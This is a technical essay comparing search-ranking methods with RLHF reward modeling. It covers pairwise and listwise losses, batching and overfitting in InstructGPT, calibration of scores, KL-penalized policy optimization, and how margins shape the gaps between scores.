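λ_A = 0.731 + 0.269 = 1.000

λ_B = −0.731 + 0.119 = −0.612

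λ_C = −0.269 − 0.119 = −0.388

Document A moves up and the other two move down. The three λ values add up to zero because each pair pushes its two documents equally hard in opposite directions. Burges and colleagues compare the λ values to physical forces and make the zero total a design rule, since a nonzero total would push the query's average score up or down indefinitely.

Training on a query with n documents then has three steps. The program runs each document through the network to get its score, computes the n values of λ from the scores, and makes a second forward pass and one backward pass for each document. Burges and colleagues note that storing the network's internal values would make the second forward pass unnecessary. The number of pair terms still grows with the square of n, but each requires only a subtraction and an exponential. The number of passes through the network,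 which take far more computation, grows in proportion to n.

The gradient is unchanged, so the only gain is speed. On 1,000 web queries, the new version trained a one-layer network 5.1 times as fast as the old one and a two-layer network 8.0 times as fast. The larger gain for the two-layer network is expected, because each avoided pass would have taken more computation.

In a second test, Burges and colleagues used artificial data and varied the number of documents per query, n, from 4,000 to 512,000. Training time grew as n to the power 1.943 in the old version and 1.185 in the new one, so doubling the number of documents multiplied the time by 3.8 in the old version and 2.3 in the new one. They say the old version's exponent is below 2 because documents with equal grades form no pairs. That can be only part of the reason, since leaving out a fixed share of the pairs would shorten the training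 time without changing the exponent.

InstructGPT's reward model uses the same saving. Ouyang and colleagues run each answer through the model once and compute the losses of all its pairs from the stored scores. The numbers for the smallest and largest rankings that their labelers made are:

| | 4 answers | 9 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 36 |
| Scorings if the program handles each pair separately | 12 | 72 |
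| Scorings if it handles each answer once | 4 | 9 |
| Pairs that contain a given answer | 3 | 8 |

Grouping all comparisons from one prompt reduces the number of scorings for K answers from K(K − 1) to K. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as K passes instead of K(K − 1)/2 because they count scoring both answers in a pair as one pass. The arithmetic on pairs of scores takes almost no compute compared with running a 6-billion-parameter model to produce each score, so the actual speed-up should be close to the full ratio of K − 1.

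This saving was published in the search literature 16 years before InstructGPT. It no longer requires a special derivation. If a programmer computes the K scores first and then the pair losses from them, current neural network software adds up the pair terms for each score before backpropagating through the network.

### Repeated answers and overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues had a second reason for grouping, which they say they discovered during training. They first shuffled all the comparisons into one data set, which scattered the 36 pairs from one ranking among pairs from other prompts. A single pass made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training comparisons at the expense of its predictions for new ones. When they instead treated all the pairs from a prompt as one unit of a batch, the overfitting stopped. They report much better accuracy and log loss on validation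 data but give no figures.

Their explanation is that the model trains on the same answers repeatedly. If each comparison from a ranking of K answers is a separate data point, an answer can contribute to K − 1 different updates. In a ranking of nine, the model trains on each answer eight times in what is nominally one pass, so a shuffled pass repeats each text much as several ordinary passes would. Other results from the same project support this explanation. Reward-model training was quite sensitive to the number of passes, and a second pass quickly worsened the validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

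Ouyang and colleagues mention that comparisons from one labeling task are strongly correlated. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking without ties carries at most 18.5 bits of information. The ranking yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which could carry up to 36 bits if they were independent. A program that shuffles these pairs as separate examples treats the ranking as about twice as much evidence as it can contain.

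The change in batching may have reduced the number of updates as well as the repetition of answers. The final reward model trained on batches of 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons each, so about 33,000 prompts gave a little over 500 updates. If the shuffled version used batches of 64 comparisons, it made many more updates from the same rankings. Making fewer updates on larger batches could explain some of the improvement even if repeated answers did no harm. Separating the two effects would require a run with shuffled pairs and the same number of updates.

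Search researchers had compared the same two ways of batching and seen no such effect. For their timing tests, Burges and colleagues ran the original RankNet both with an update for every pair and with one update per query. Running time and progress per pass over the data were similar, so batching alone does not save computation. In their later ranking experiments, they trained for 200 or 300 passes.

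The size of the model relative to the data probably explains the difference. The timing tests on web data used 26,000 documents, from 1,000 queries with about 26 documents each. The larger of the two networks had 367 inputs and ten hidden units, or roughly 3,700 weights. A network that small cannot memorize individual documents, so it can safely be trained on each one many times. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and at most 297,000 answers to learn from. Its input included the full text of each answer, and it had ample capacity to memorize which answers had been preferred.

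A reader of the LambdaRank paper in 2022 would therefore have known how to score each answer once, but not to expect the overfitting. If anything, the two batching methods converged similarly, which suggested that the choice between them was harmless. On this evidence, the overfitting result was new and came from training very large pretrained models on small sets of comparisons.

Later reward-model researchers adopted this grouping as a practical rule. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, describe a reward model for Chinese, trained on about 28,000 prompts with slightly more than five answers each. They put all of a prompt's answers into one batch if there is room and move any that do not fit to later batches. No answer appears in two batches, but pairs whose answers land in different batches are skipped. If a prompt has six answers and only four fit, the model trains on six pairs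 from the first batch and one from the next, and the other eight are skipped. Wen and colleagues cite InstructGPT for the danger of overfitting and add that the method avoids redundant passes. Their experiments vary the training data and model size but not the batching, so they do not show how much the grouping helps.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a more drastic remedy in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then trained reward models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist rated higher. Five hypotheses give ten pairs. Models trained on all ten were about 90% accurate on the training pairs but below 60% on test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers blamed pairs that follow from others by transitivity: if a scientist rates A above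 B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. They kept only the four pairs of hypotheses that were adjacent in each scientist's ranking.

Repetition can explain this result as well as transitivity can. Each hypothesis appears in four comparisons when all ten pairs are used, but in only one or two when training uses just the consecutive pairs. If training spread the ten pairs over different updates, as happened when InstructGPT's reward model overfitted, putting them in one update might have prevented overfitting without discarding six of them. Bao and colleagues also removed inferable pairs from their main test set of 5,000. Pairs far apart in a ranking tend to be the easiest to get right, so accuracy will differ between a training set that includes them and a test set that doesn't, even without overfitting.

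Keeping only consecutive pairs also has drawbacks. Four pairs determine the order of all five hypotheses only if the list is sorted by rating. With ratings of 7, 3 and 6 in that order, the consecutive pairs show that the first and third hypotheses both beat the second, but not which of those two is better. If the list is sorted, the pairs kept are those with the smallest differences in rating, where a scientist's judgment is least certain. Making one update per group keeps all the comparisons and limits the repetition, so it is the better first choice when the answers fit into memory together.

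### Equal weight for each query or prompt

A ranking of nine answers yields six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. If every pair counts equally, the prompt with nine answers has six times the influence on the reward model, although the number of answers says nothing about how important the prompt is. Ouyang and colleagues divide the loss by the number of possible pairs:

loss for a prompt = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) · Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), summed over its pairs

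Each pair from a ranking of nine then has a weight of 1/36 and each pair from a ranking of four has a weight of 1/6, so each prompt has a total weight of 1. Their printed formula puts the fraction in front of an average over the whole data set of comparisons. Taken literally, this divides by the number of pairs twice when K is fixed and is ambiguous when K varies. The version above is the reading that fits their description of a prompt as one element of a batch.

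Fixing the same total weight for every prompt is a design choice. Dividing a prompt's summed loss by K − 1, rather than by the number of pairs, would give each answer the same weight, so a prompt with nine answers would count 2.25 times as much as one with four. One argument for this is that the larger ranking contains more information and took the labeler longer to make. With equal weight per prompt, the extra answers make the prompt's contribution more reliable but not larger.

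The imbalance in search is greater because it depends on the documents' grades as well as their number. Suppose two queries each have 20 documents, each graded relevant or irrelevant. If the first query has one relevant document, it gives 19 pairs, and if the second has ten, it gives 100. In the LambdaRank paper's version of RankNet training, the gradient for a query is a sum over its pairs, so the second query tends to change the weights more. But Burges and colleagues evaluated their rankers by NDCG averaged over queries, which counts both queries equally.

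Search researchers corrected for this mismatch 16 years before InstructGPT. In *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* (2006), Cao, Xu and colleagues warned that training could favor queries with many relevant documents, and they changed RankSVM's hinge loss to prevent it. Two papers from 2008 made the query the basic unit more generally. In *Query-level loss functions for information retrieval*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues defined a loss on a query's whole list of documents. In *Query-Level Stability and Generalization in Learning to Rank*, Lan, Liu and colleagues analyzed how well rankers perform on new queries, treating queries rather than document pairs as the units of data.

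### All pairs or one likelihood for the ranking

A labeler who ranks nine answers makes one judgment with many parts, and splitting it into 36 pairs is only one way to use it. The Plackett–Luce model assigns a probability to the ranking as a whole. It describes the labeler as choosing the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step the probability of choosing an answer is its strength, e^s, divided by the total strength of the answers still available:

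P(y₁ above y₂ above … above y_K) = Π e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K)), multiplied over k = 1 to K − 1

For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which search researchers would call a listwise loss.

The all-pairs loss treats the comparisons as independent, so it assigns some probability to sets of results that no ranking can produce. Three answers with equal scores give three comparisons and eight equally likely sets of results. Two of the eight are cycles, so the six possible rankings together receive three-quarters of the probability. For nine answers with equal scores, the rankings together receive about five millionths of the probability. Plackett–Luce assigns probability only to rankings.

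The choice between the all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses affects how much each prompt counts. At equal scores, the all-pairs loss is 36 log 2 = 24.95 for nine answers and 6 log 2 = 4.16 for four, a ratio of six. The Plackett–Luce loss is log 362,880 = 12.80 for nine answers and log 24 = 3.18 for four, a ratio of about four, which matches the ratio of the information in the two rankings. The Plackett–Luce loss does not add implied comparisons as if they were new evidence, but a prompt with more answers still counts for more unless the loss also contains a normalizing factor.

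The two losses also push scores by different amounts. When three answers have equal scores, the pairwise loss summed over all pairs pushes the score of the answer ranked first up by 1 and the score of the answer ranked last down by 1, and leaves the middle score unchanged. Plackett–Luce pushes the first up by 0.67, the middle one up by 0.17 and the last down by 0.83. If labelers choose as the Plackett–Luce model describes, both losses lead to the same scores given enough data, because the model implies Bradley–Terry probabilities for every pair.

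The model assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same regardless of the other options. People's choices often violate this assumption. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of guessing someone's favorite pet. If dogs and cats are equally popular, "dog" and "cat" should each have a probability of one-half. Adding "feline" as a third option should leave "dog" at one-half and divide the other half between "cat" and "feline". The model instead gives each word one-third. Such near-duplicates are common among answers because there are many ways to say nearly the same thing.

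When the data record only the best answer in each set, the fitted scores can favor an answer that most people don't prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, and each set contains two interchangeable answers of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits its votes, so the three answers win 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. Fitting scores to these shares puts the minority's answer ahead by log(4/3) = 0.29. If each set had one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would be ahead by log(60/40) = 0.41.

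Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Every answer was to the same question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 generated short answers and GPT-4 generated more informative ones. GPT-4 also labeled the answers, preferring an informative one 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time, so it chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases regardless of how many the set contained. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs when trained on sets with one answer from each model, but in less than 50% when trained on sets with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

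This happens because three answers that split 70% of the votes get 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer, so the loss gives GPT-3.5 a lead of 0.25. Xu and colleagues prove that when the data contain two kinds of answers, the kind the majority prefers loses if its average share of the answers, in sets that contain both kinds, is larger than its share of the votes. In the experiment these shares were 75% and 70%. The failure is therefore more likely when the policy already writes mostly good answers. They prove the same result for DPO.

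This experiment used only one question and a simulated labeler, though Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. It also tests only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce formula, the choice of the best answer from the full set. A complete ranking also includes the later choices among the remaining answers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such a choice into several pairwise ones might be more robust, but this does not help in the three-answer example. If the chosen answer counts as beating each of the other two, the majority's answers win 60 comparisons with the minority's answer for every 80 they lose, and the minority's answer again leads by log(80/60) = 0.29. This happens because when a member of the majority picks one of the two good answers, the data don't record that this person also prefers the other one to the minority's answer.

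Complete rankings do record it. If everyone in the example ranks all three answers and orders the two interchangeable ones at random, both losses put the majority's answers ahead. The all-pairs loss gives a lead of 0.41, which corresponds to the true majority of 60%. Plackett–Luce gives 0.69, which corresponds to 67%. The pairs from a full ranking are the same comparisons that separate pairwise questions would have produced, so the all-pairs loss still estimates each pair correctly even though these people violate IIA.

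The all-pairs loss is less at risk in this example because InstructGPT's labelers ranked all the answers they saw. The risk is greater for systems that record only the chosen answer, such as a tool that suggests several replies to a customer-service agent and is trained on the one the agent selects.

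## Using the score to order a list and using it as a reward

A search engine uses the scores only to sort documents. Three documents scoring 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1 would appear in the same order if they scored 300, 2 and 1, so users would see the same page and NDCG would have the same value. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the list unchanged.

Best-of-n sampling, a common use of reward models, also depends only on the order of the scores. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the language model is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one, and good answers always score higher. With n = 3, the program returns a good answer unless all three are bad, so the probability is 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875. This probability is the same whether good answers lead by 0.01 or by 10.

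Reinforcement learning is different because the size of the reward enters the objective.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Averaged over the policy's answers, the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], summed over all possible answers y

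The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

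For any two answers, the log odds under the best policy equal the log odds under the starting model plus the reward gap divided by β. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives odds of e² ≈ 7.4 to 1.

| Probability of the better answer | Gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

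Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by trial can undo a uniform change of scale. An uneven change is harder to correct. For example, if three answers start out equally likely and have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, for an average reward of 1.85. If the reward model scores them 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is still correct, but the probabilities become 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01 and the average true reward drops to 1.53. Restoring the 7.4-to-1 preference for the best answer over the second would require lowering β to 0.05, which would weaken the penalty tenfold everywhere else.

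The choice between losses therefore matters more when the score is used as a reward than in search. The logistic loss produces a gap of 1.39 for an 80% majority and 0.41 for a 60% majority. At β = 0.5, the preferred answer then has a probability of 0.94 in the first case and 0.69 in the second under the best policy. The hinge loss produces a gap of 1 for both majorities, so the probability is 0.88 in both cases. A search engine would sort the two items in the same order under either loss.

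### Order consistency and the case for a classifier

Sun and colleagues argue instead that the Bradley–Terry model does more than reward modeling requires, and that an ordinary binary classifier can replace it. Their argument depends on four premises.

The first assumption is that labelers pick the answer with the higher true reward at least half the time, and more often as the difference in reward grows. The paper's analysis of comparisons across prompts also uses this assumption. It is mild, and the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy it.

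Next, they claim that a scorer that agrees with the labels will also agree with the true order. This is plausible, since the true order matches more labels than any other order when labelers are right more often than not. But their formal guarantee is much weaker. If the scorer disagrees with a fraction q of the labels, the best bound their result can give is that at least 1 − 4√q of pairs are in the right order, which beats guessing only if q is below 1/64 (about 1.6%). No scorer can agree with fresh labels more often than the labelers are right, and in the experiments between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

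The third premise is that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call a scorer *order consistent* if it ranks every pair as the true reward does, which makes its scores an increasing function of the true rewards. They accept that such a function may change the preference probabilities but say that it "won't affect optimization results", and they give sampling-based optimization as an example.

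Finally, a classifier can learn the order from single answers instead of pairs. Each answer is labeled "won" or "lost", and the classifier's log odds serve as the score. If it predicts both labels of a pair correctly, it also orders the pair correctly. Any standard classifier works, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that can be trained on the difference between two outputs.

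Order is enough for best-of-n sampling but not for the KL-penalized objective, as the classifier shows. Suppose there are only two answers, and the better one wins 73% of their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.73/0.27) = 1. The classifier gives the better answer log odds of +1 and the other log odds of −1, so its gap is 2. At β = 0.5, replacing the Bradley–Terry model with the classifier raises the best policy's probability of giving the better answer from 0.88 to 0.98, although both models learned from the same votes.

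With more than two answers, the distortion is not a simple doubling, because the classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical opponent. For three answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 5, 1 and 0, each compared equally often with the other two, the gaps of 4 and 1 become 4.90 and 1.32, so no single value of β corrects both.

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, so the order of the scores is enough to determine it. But developers stop training long before the policy reaches that point, and how far it has moved by then depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

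Sun and colleagues tested the classifier in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two public data sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model with adjustable noise replaced the human labelers. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees working from a fixed numerical representation of each text. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as label errors increased, and they stayed ahead at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

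All these results come from best-of-500 sampling. Sun and colleagues chose it because it needs no tuning and because running PPO for 12,000 configurations would have taken too much compute. That choice is reasonable, but it means they tested the classifier only where the disputed premise is true by construction. The experiments are good evidence for using a classifier to select answers, but they provide little evidence about using one to train a policy.

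### A free offset for every prompt

The logistic pairwise loss leaves an additive constant free for each prompt. In theory, this constant does not change the best policy, because adding 10 to every score multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by the same factor.

DPO depends on the pairwise loss staying the same when a constant is added to the scores of both answers to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the reward, β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer, but Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their scores and only the first term remains in the loss.

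The offset becomes a nuisance when a program estimates gradients from a handful of sampled answers. Basic policy-gradient training raises the log probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 102.0 and 100.5, it pushes hard toward whichever answer it happened to sample, and the useful difference of 1.5 emerges only after averaging over many samples. Developers have several ways to remove the common part:

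- InstructGPT's bias term corrects only the overall level, so differences between prompts remain.
- PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. Subtracting this prediction removes most of a prompt's offset if the prediction is good.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others, which cancels the offset exactly.
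- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and usually also divides by its standard deviation. This removes the scale of each prompt's rewards along with their level. With two answers in a group, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 2 then have the same effect.

Rewards can also be centered while the reward model is training. A small penalty on (s_preferred + s_rejected)² pulls the average of each pair's scores toward zero without favoring any particular gap between them. As a result, two excellent answers to one prompt end up with the same average score as two terrible answers to another. This doesn't harm a policy trained on the reward, but it would mislead a developer who keeps only answers scoring above some threshold for further training. The classifier of Sun and colleagues centers scores in a similar way, because each prompt has as many wins as losses when the two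 answers in every pair respond to the same prompt.

Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing levels, and Sun and colleagues found that training on them produced clearly better reward models than training on pairs from the same prompt. Better levels cannot explain the improvement, because the models were tested with best-of-500 sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt and is unaffected by offsets. The gain was large when the researchers paired similar answers, the middle two of ten by rank, and mostly disappeared when they paired the best with the worst. The labeler was a program that used one scale for all prompts, so the results do not settle the doubt about human labelers.

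One model can serve as both the reward model and PPO's value model. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, added two terms to the logistic pairwise loss so that the score partway through an answer approximates the expected final score. Using the resulting model in both roles cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with no loss in the quality of the trained model. The added terms penalize only differences between scores within one answer, so they also leave the prompt's offset free. This isn't a problem for the value model, because it learns the same offset as the reward model it has to predict.

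*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) avoids the offset by changing the reward. The policy is trained to maximize the probability that its answer beats a reference answer to the same prompt, so any constant common to both answers cancels. This also changes the gaps between answers. If the reference scores 0 and two answers score 1 and 3, their logistic win probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95, so a gap of 2 shrinks to 0.22. At β = 0.5, if the two answers start out equally likely, the better answer's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.61. The new reward also makes it harder to design a value model, because the reward depends on a reference answer that the policy cannot see while writing. A value model that ignores the reference leaves out something the reward depends on, while one that uses it relies on information the policy doesn't have.

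### Calibrating ranking scores for advertising

Search companies ran into the limits of ranking scores in advertising. An advertiser bids an amount per click, and the expected income from showing an ad is the bid times the probability of a click. An ad with a $1 bid and a 4% click rate is worth 4 cents per view, and one with a $3 bid and a 1% click rate is worth 3 cents. If a model predicts click rates of 4% and 2%, the order is right, but the second ad's expected income comes out at 6 cents and the company shows the wrong ad. The predictions also affect the prices advertisers pay. For both reasons, the predictions have to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 2% of ad views with a predicted click rate of 2% should lead to a click.

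Sculley's *Combined Regression and Ranking* (2010) is an early paper that treats accurate ordering and accurate numerical prediction as distinct goals. Its method minimizes a weighted sum of a ranking loss and a regression loss. On several large tasks, including predicting ad clicks, it often matched the better of the two single-purpose methods on each goal. For rare events, including the ranking loss could even improve the numerical predictions.

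Others converted the scores to probabilities after training. According to *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022), Tagami and colleagues did this in 2013 with an ad ranker trained with a squared hinge loss on pairs. They used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve σ(a·s + b) of the score s to the observed outcomes.

Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, fitted a more flexible curve using isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence of predictions closest to the outcomes. Suppose five ads, in order of increasing score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a click. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the method averages them, giving predictions of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Any new ad scoring above these five would get a click probability of 1, a weakness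 that Menon and colleagues point out. They also proved that if a scorer has the best possible ordering and its outputs are calibrated, the outputs equal the true probabilities.

This result depends on comparing clicked and unclicked items across the whole data set. In Chapelle and Chang's formulation, RankNet and RankSVM compare documents only within a query, so a score of 3 might correspond to a click rate of 2% for one query and 10% for another, and no single curve can convert scores to click rates for both. Hallman, in *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, calls the scores of a pairwise model "individually meaningless" and discards them. In his system for ads at eBay, a small logistic regression takes an item's rank under the pairwise model and the score of a second model trained on single items. The change raised the click rate on the live site without reducing ad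 revenue.

By 2010, people working on search and advertising knew that a score may sort items well even if its numerical values are useless. Their remedies carry over only partly to reward models, because the remedies need an outcome for each item, such as a click, and preference data contain only comparisons. Comparisons can still show whether the gaps between scores are accurate. Among pairs with a predicted gap of 1.39, labelers should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 80% of the time. For training a policy, checking the gaps is more useful than checking the overall level of the scores, because what the policy learns depends on the gaps between answers to the same prompt and not on the level.

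### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Researchers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. Like NDCG, accuracy depends only on order. It should therefore predict results well for best-of-n sampling and less well for reinforcement learning.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

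Malik and colleagues then trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data reached 60.3. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 did about as well as DPO, despite the large difference in accuracy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. They conclude that a developer should use the training recipe of a top reward model rather than the model itself.

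Evidence from 2026 is less favorable even for best-of-n sampling. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank by accuracy on individual users' preferences with how they rank by results in use. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, while two older data sets adapted for the same purpose give between 0.03 and 0.14. NDCG for the same comparison is above 0.9, but it stays high even for mediocre orderings of a short list. The older data sets reach about 0.66 to 0.70 with almost no rank correlation. The comparison covers only six reward models, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.37 from zero.

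These studies compare reward models that differ in many ways at once. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the size of the gaps between answers' rewards. They used an existing reward model in place of human judgment to supply the "true" reward. They built a second reward with exactly the same ranking of answers but smaller gaps, and trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public data set. They put all rewards on a common scale. In this table, reward variance is the variance of the reward across the answers that the starting policy tends to write.

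| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on public answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues used each of them to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward with a perfect ranking but squeezed gaps between scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that an increasing transformation of the reward does not affect optimization.

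A policy with two possible answers shows why. If it gives the better answer with probability p, the slope of its average reward with respect to the log odds of that answer is p(1 − p) times the gap between the two rewards. When the gap is small, the slope is small and training is slow, however certain the ranking is. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

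After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation may not generalize, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which was perfectly accurate and slow by design. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the policy exploits the model's errors. Accurate models also reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. In a separate test with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise with it. Which model worked best also depended on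 the policy, because a reward model may separate one language model's typical answers well but barely separate another's. This could explain why Malik and colleagues got such poor results with mismatched models, though they did not measure the variance.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant enlarges the gaps between them, but it also enlarges the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the trends. They suggest instead training the reward model to leave a larger margin between preferred and rejected answers.

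## Margins between preferred and rejected items

A developer who wants a scorer to leave larger gaps between good and bad items can build a required gap, called a margin, into the loss. Researchers also use "margin" for the actual difference between two items' scores and for how strongly an annotator prefers one item to the other. Suppose an annotator marks answer A as "significantly better" than answer B, the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, and the loss requires a gap of 3. The margin could then mean the required gap of 3, the score difference of 1.5, or the rating "significantly better".

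| Quantity | In the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap (d) | 1.5 | The scorer |
| Margin (m) | 3 | The developer's choice of loss |
| Rated strength | "Significantly better" | The annotator |

Below, *margin* means only the target gap between the preferred and rejected items' scores in the loss. A developer may use the same margin for every pair or set it according to the rated strength of the preference. The scorer's actual gap may differ from the margin in either case.

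### A constant margin in the hinge loss

The hinge loss, max(0, m − d), is zero once the score gap reaches the margin. Any positive margin can be moved outside the loss:

max(0, m − d) = m · max(0, 1 − d/m)

Dividing all scores by m turns a problem with margin m into one with margin 1. For example, if a set of scores minimizes the loss for a margin of 1, multiplying those scores by five minimizes it for a margin of 5, and every list stays in the same order. A constant margin therefore only sets the unit of the scores, provided the scorer can scale its outputs freely, as a linear scorer can. The margin cannot be zero, because a scorer that gave every item the same score would then have zero loss.

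RankSVM adds a penalty on large weights, so multiplying the scores is no longer free. Let x be the preferred document's features minus the rejected document's, and write the weights w as m·v:

½ w·w + C Σ max(0, m − w·x) = m² · [ ½ v·v + (C/m) Σ max(0, 1 − v·x) ]

Rescaling the weights turns RankSVM with margin m into the usual RankSVM objective with C/m in place of C, the penalty for falling short of the margin. Doubling the margin therefore has the same effect on the ranking as halving C. Either change puts more emphasis on keeping the weights small and less on satisfying every pair. A developer who already tunes C gains nothing by also tuning a constant margin.

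Neural networks often train with a mild penalty on weights and stop after one or two passes over the data, so a network whose scores start near zero may never reach a large margin. When margins differ between pairs, such as 1 for one pair and 3 for another, rescaling the scores cannot make them equal.

### A constant margin in the logistic loss

With a margin m, the logistic pairwise loss becomes log(1 + e^(m − d)), where d is the preferred item's score minus the rejected item's. The gradient with respect to each score then has magnitude σ(m − d). The margin does not factor out of this loss, because the logistic loss already measures score differences in log odds.

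Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B, and let o be A's score minus B's. The average loss is

p log(1 + e^(m − o)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^(m + o))

It is lowest where its slope is zero:

p · σ(m − o) = (1 − p) · σ(m + o)

Without a margin, the solution is the familiar o = log(p/(1 − p)), which is log 3 = 1.10 if 75% prefer A. With m = 1 and z = e^o, the same condition turns into a quadratic equation:

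z²/e − 2z − 3/e = 0

Its positive solution is z = 5.94, so the best gap is log 5.94 = 1.78. A developer who reads σ(1.78) = 0.86 as the preference rate is too high by 11 percentage points. Subtracting the margin first does not help, since σ(0.78) = 0.69 is too low. The reason is that σ(o − m) and σ(−o − m), the two "probabilities" in the loss, add up to less than 1 (a model of ties would assign the remainder to ties). A developer who knows m can still recover the true rate:

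p = σ(m + o) / (σ(m + o) + σ(m − o))

The margin also changes the gaps relative to one another:

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

Without a margin, the score gap for a 90% majority is 5.4 times the gap for a 60% majority. A margin of 3 reduces this ratio to 2.2. The margin makes the loss behave more like the hinge loss, which gives every majority the same gap.

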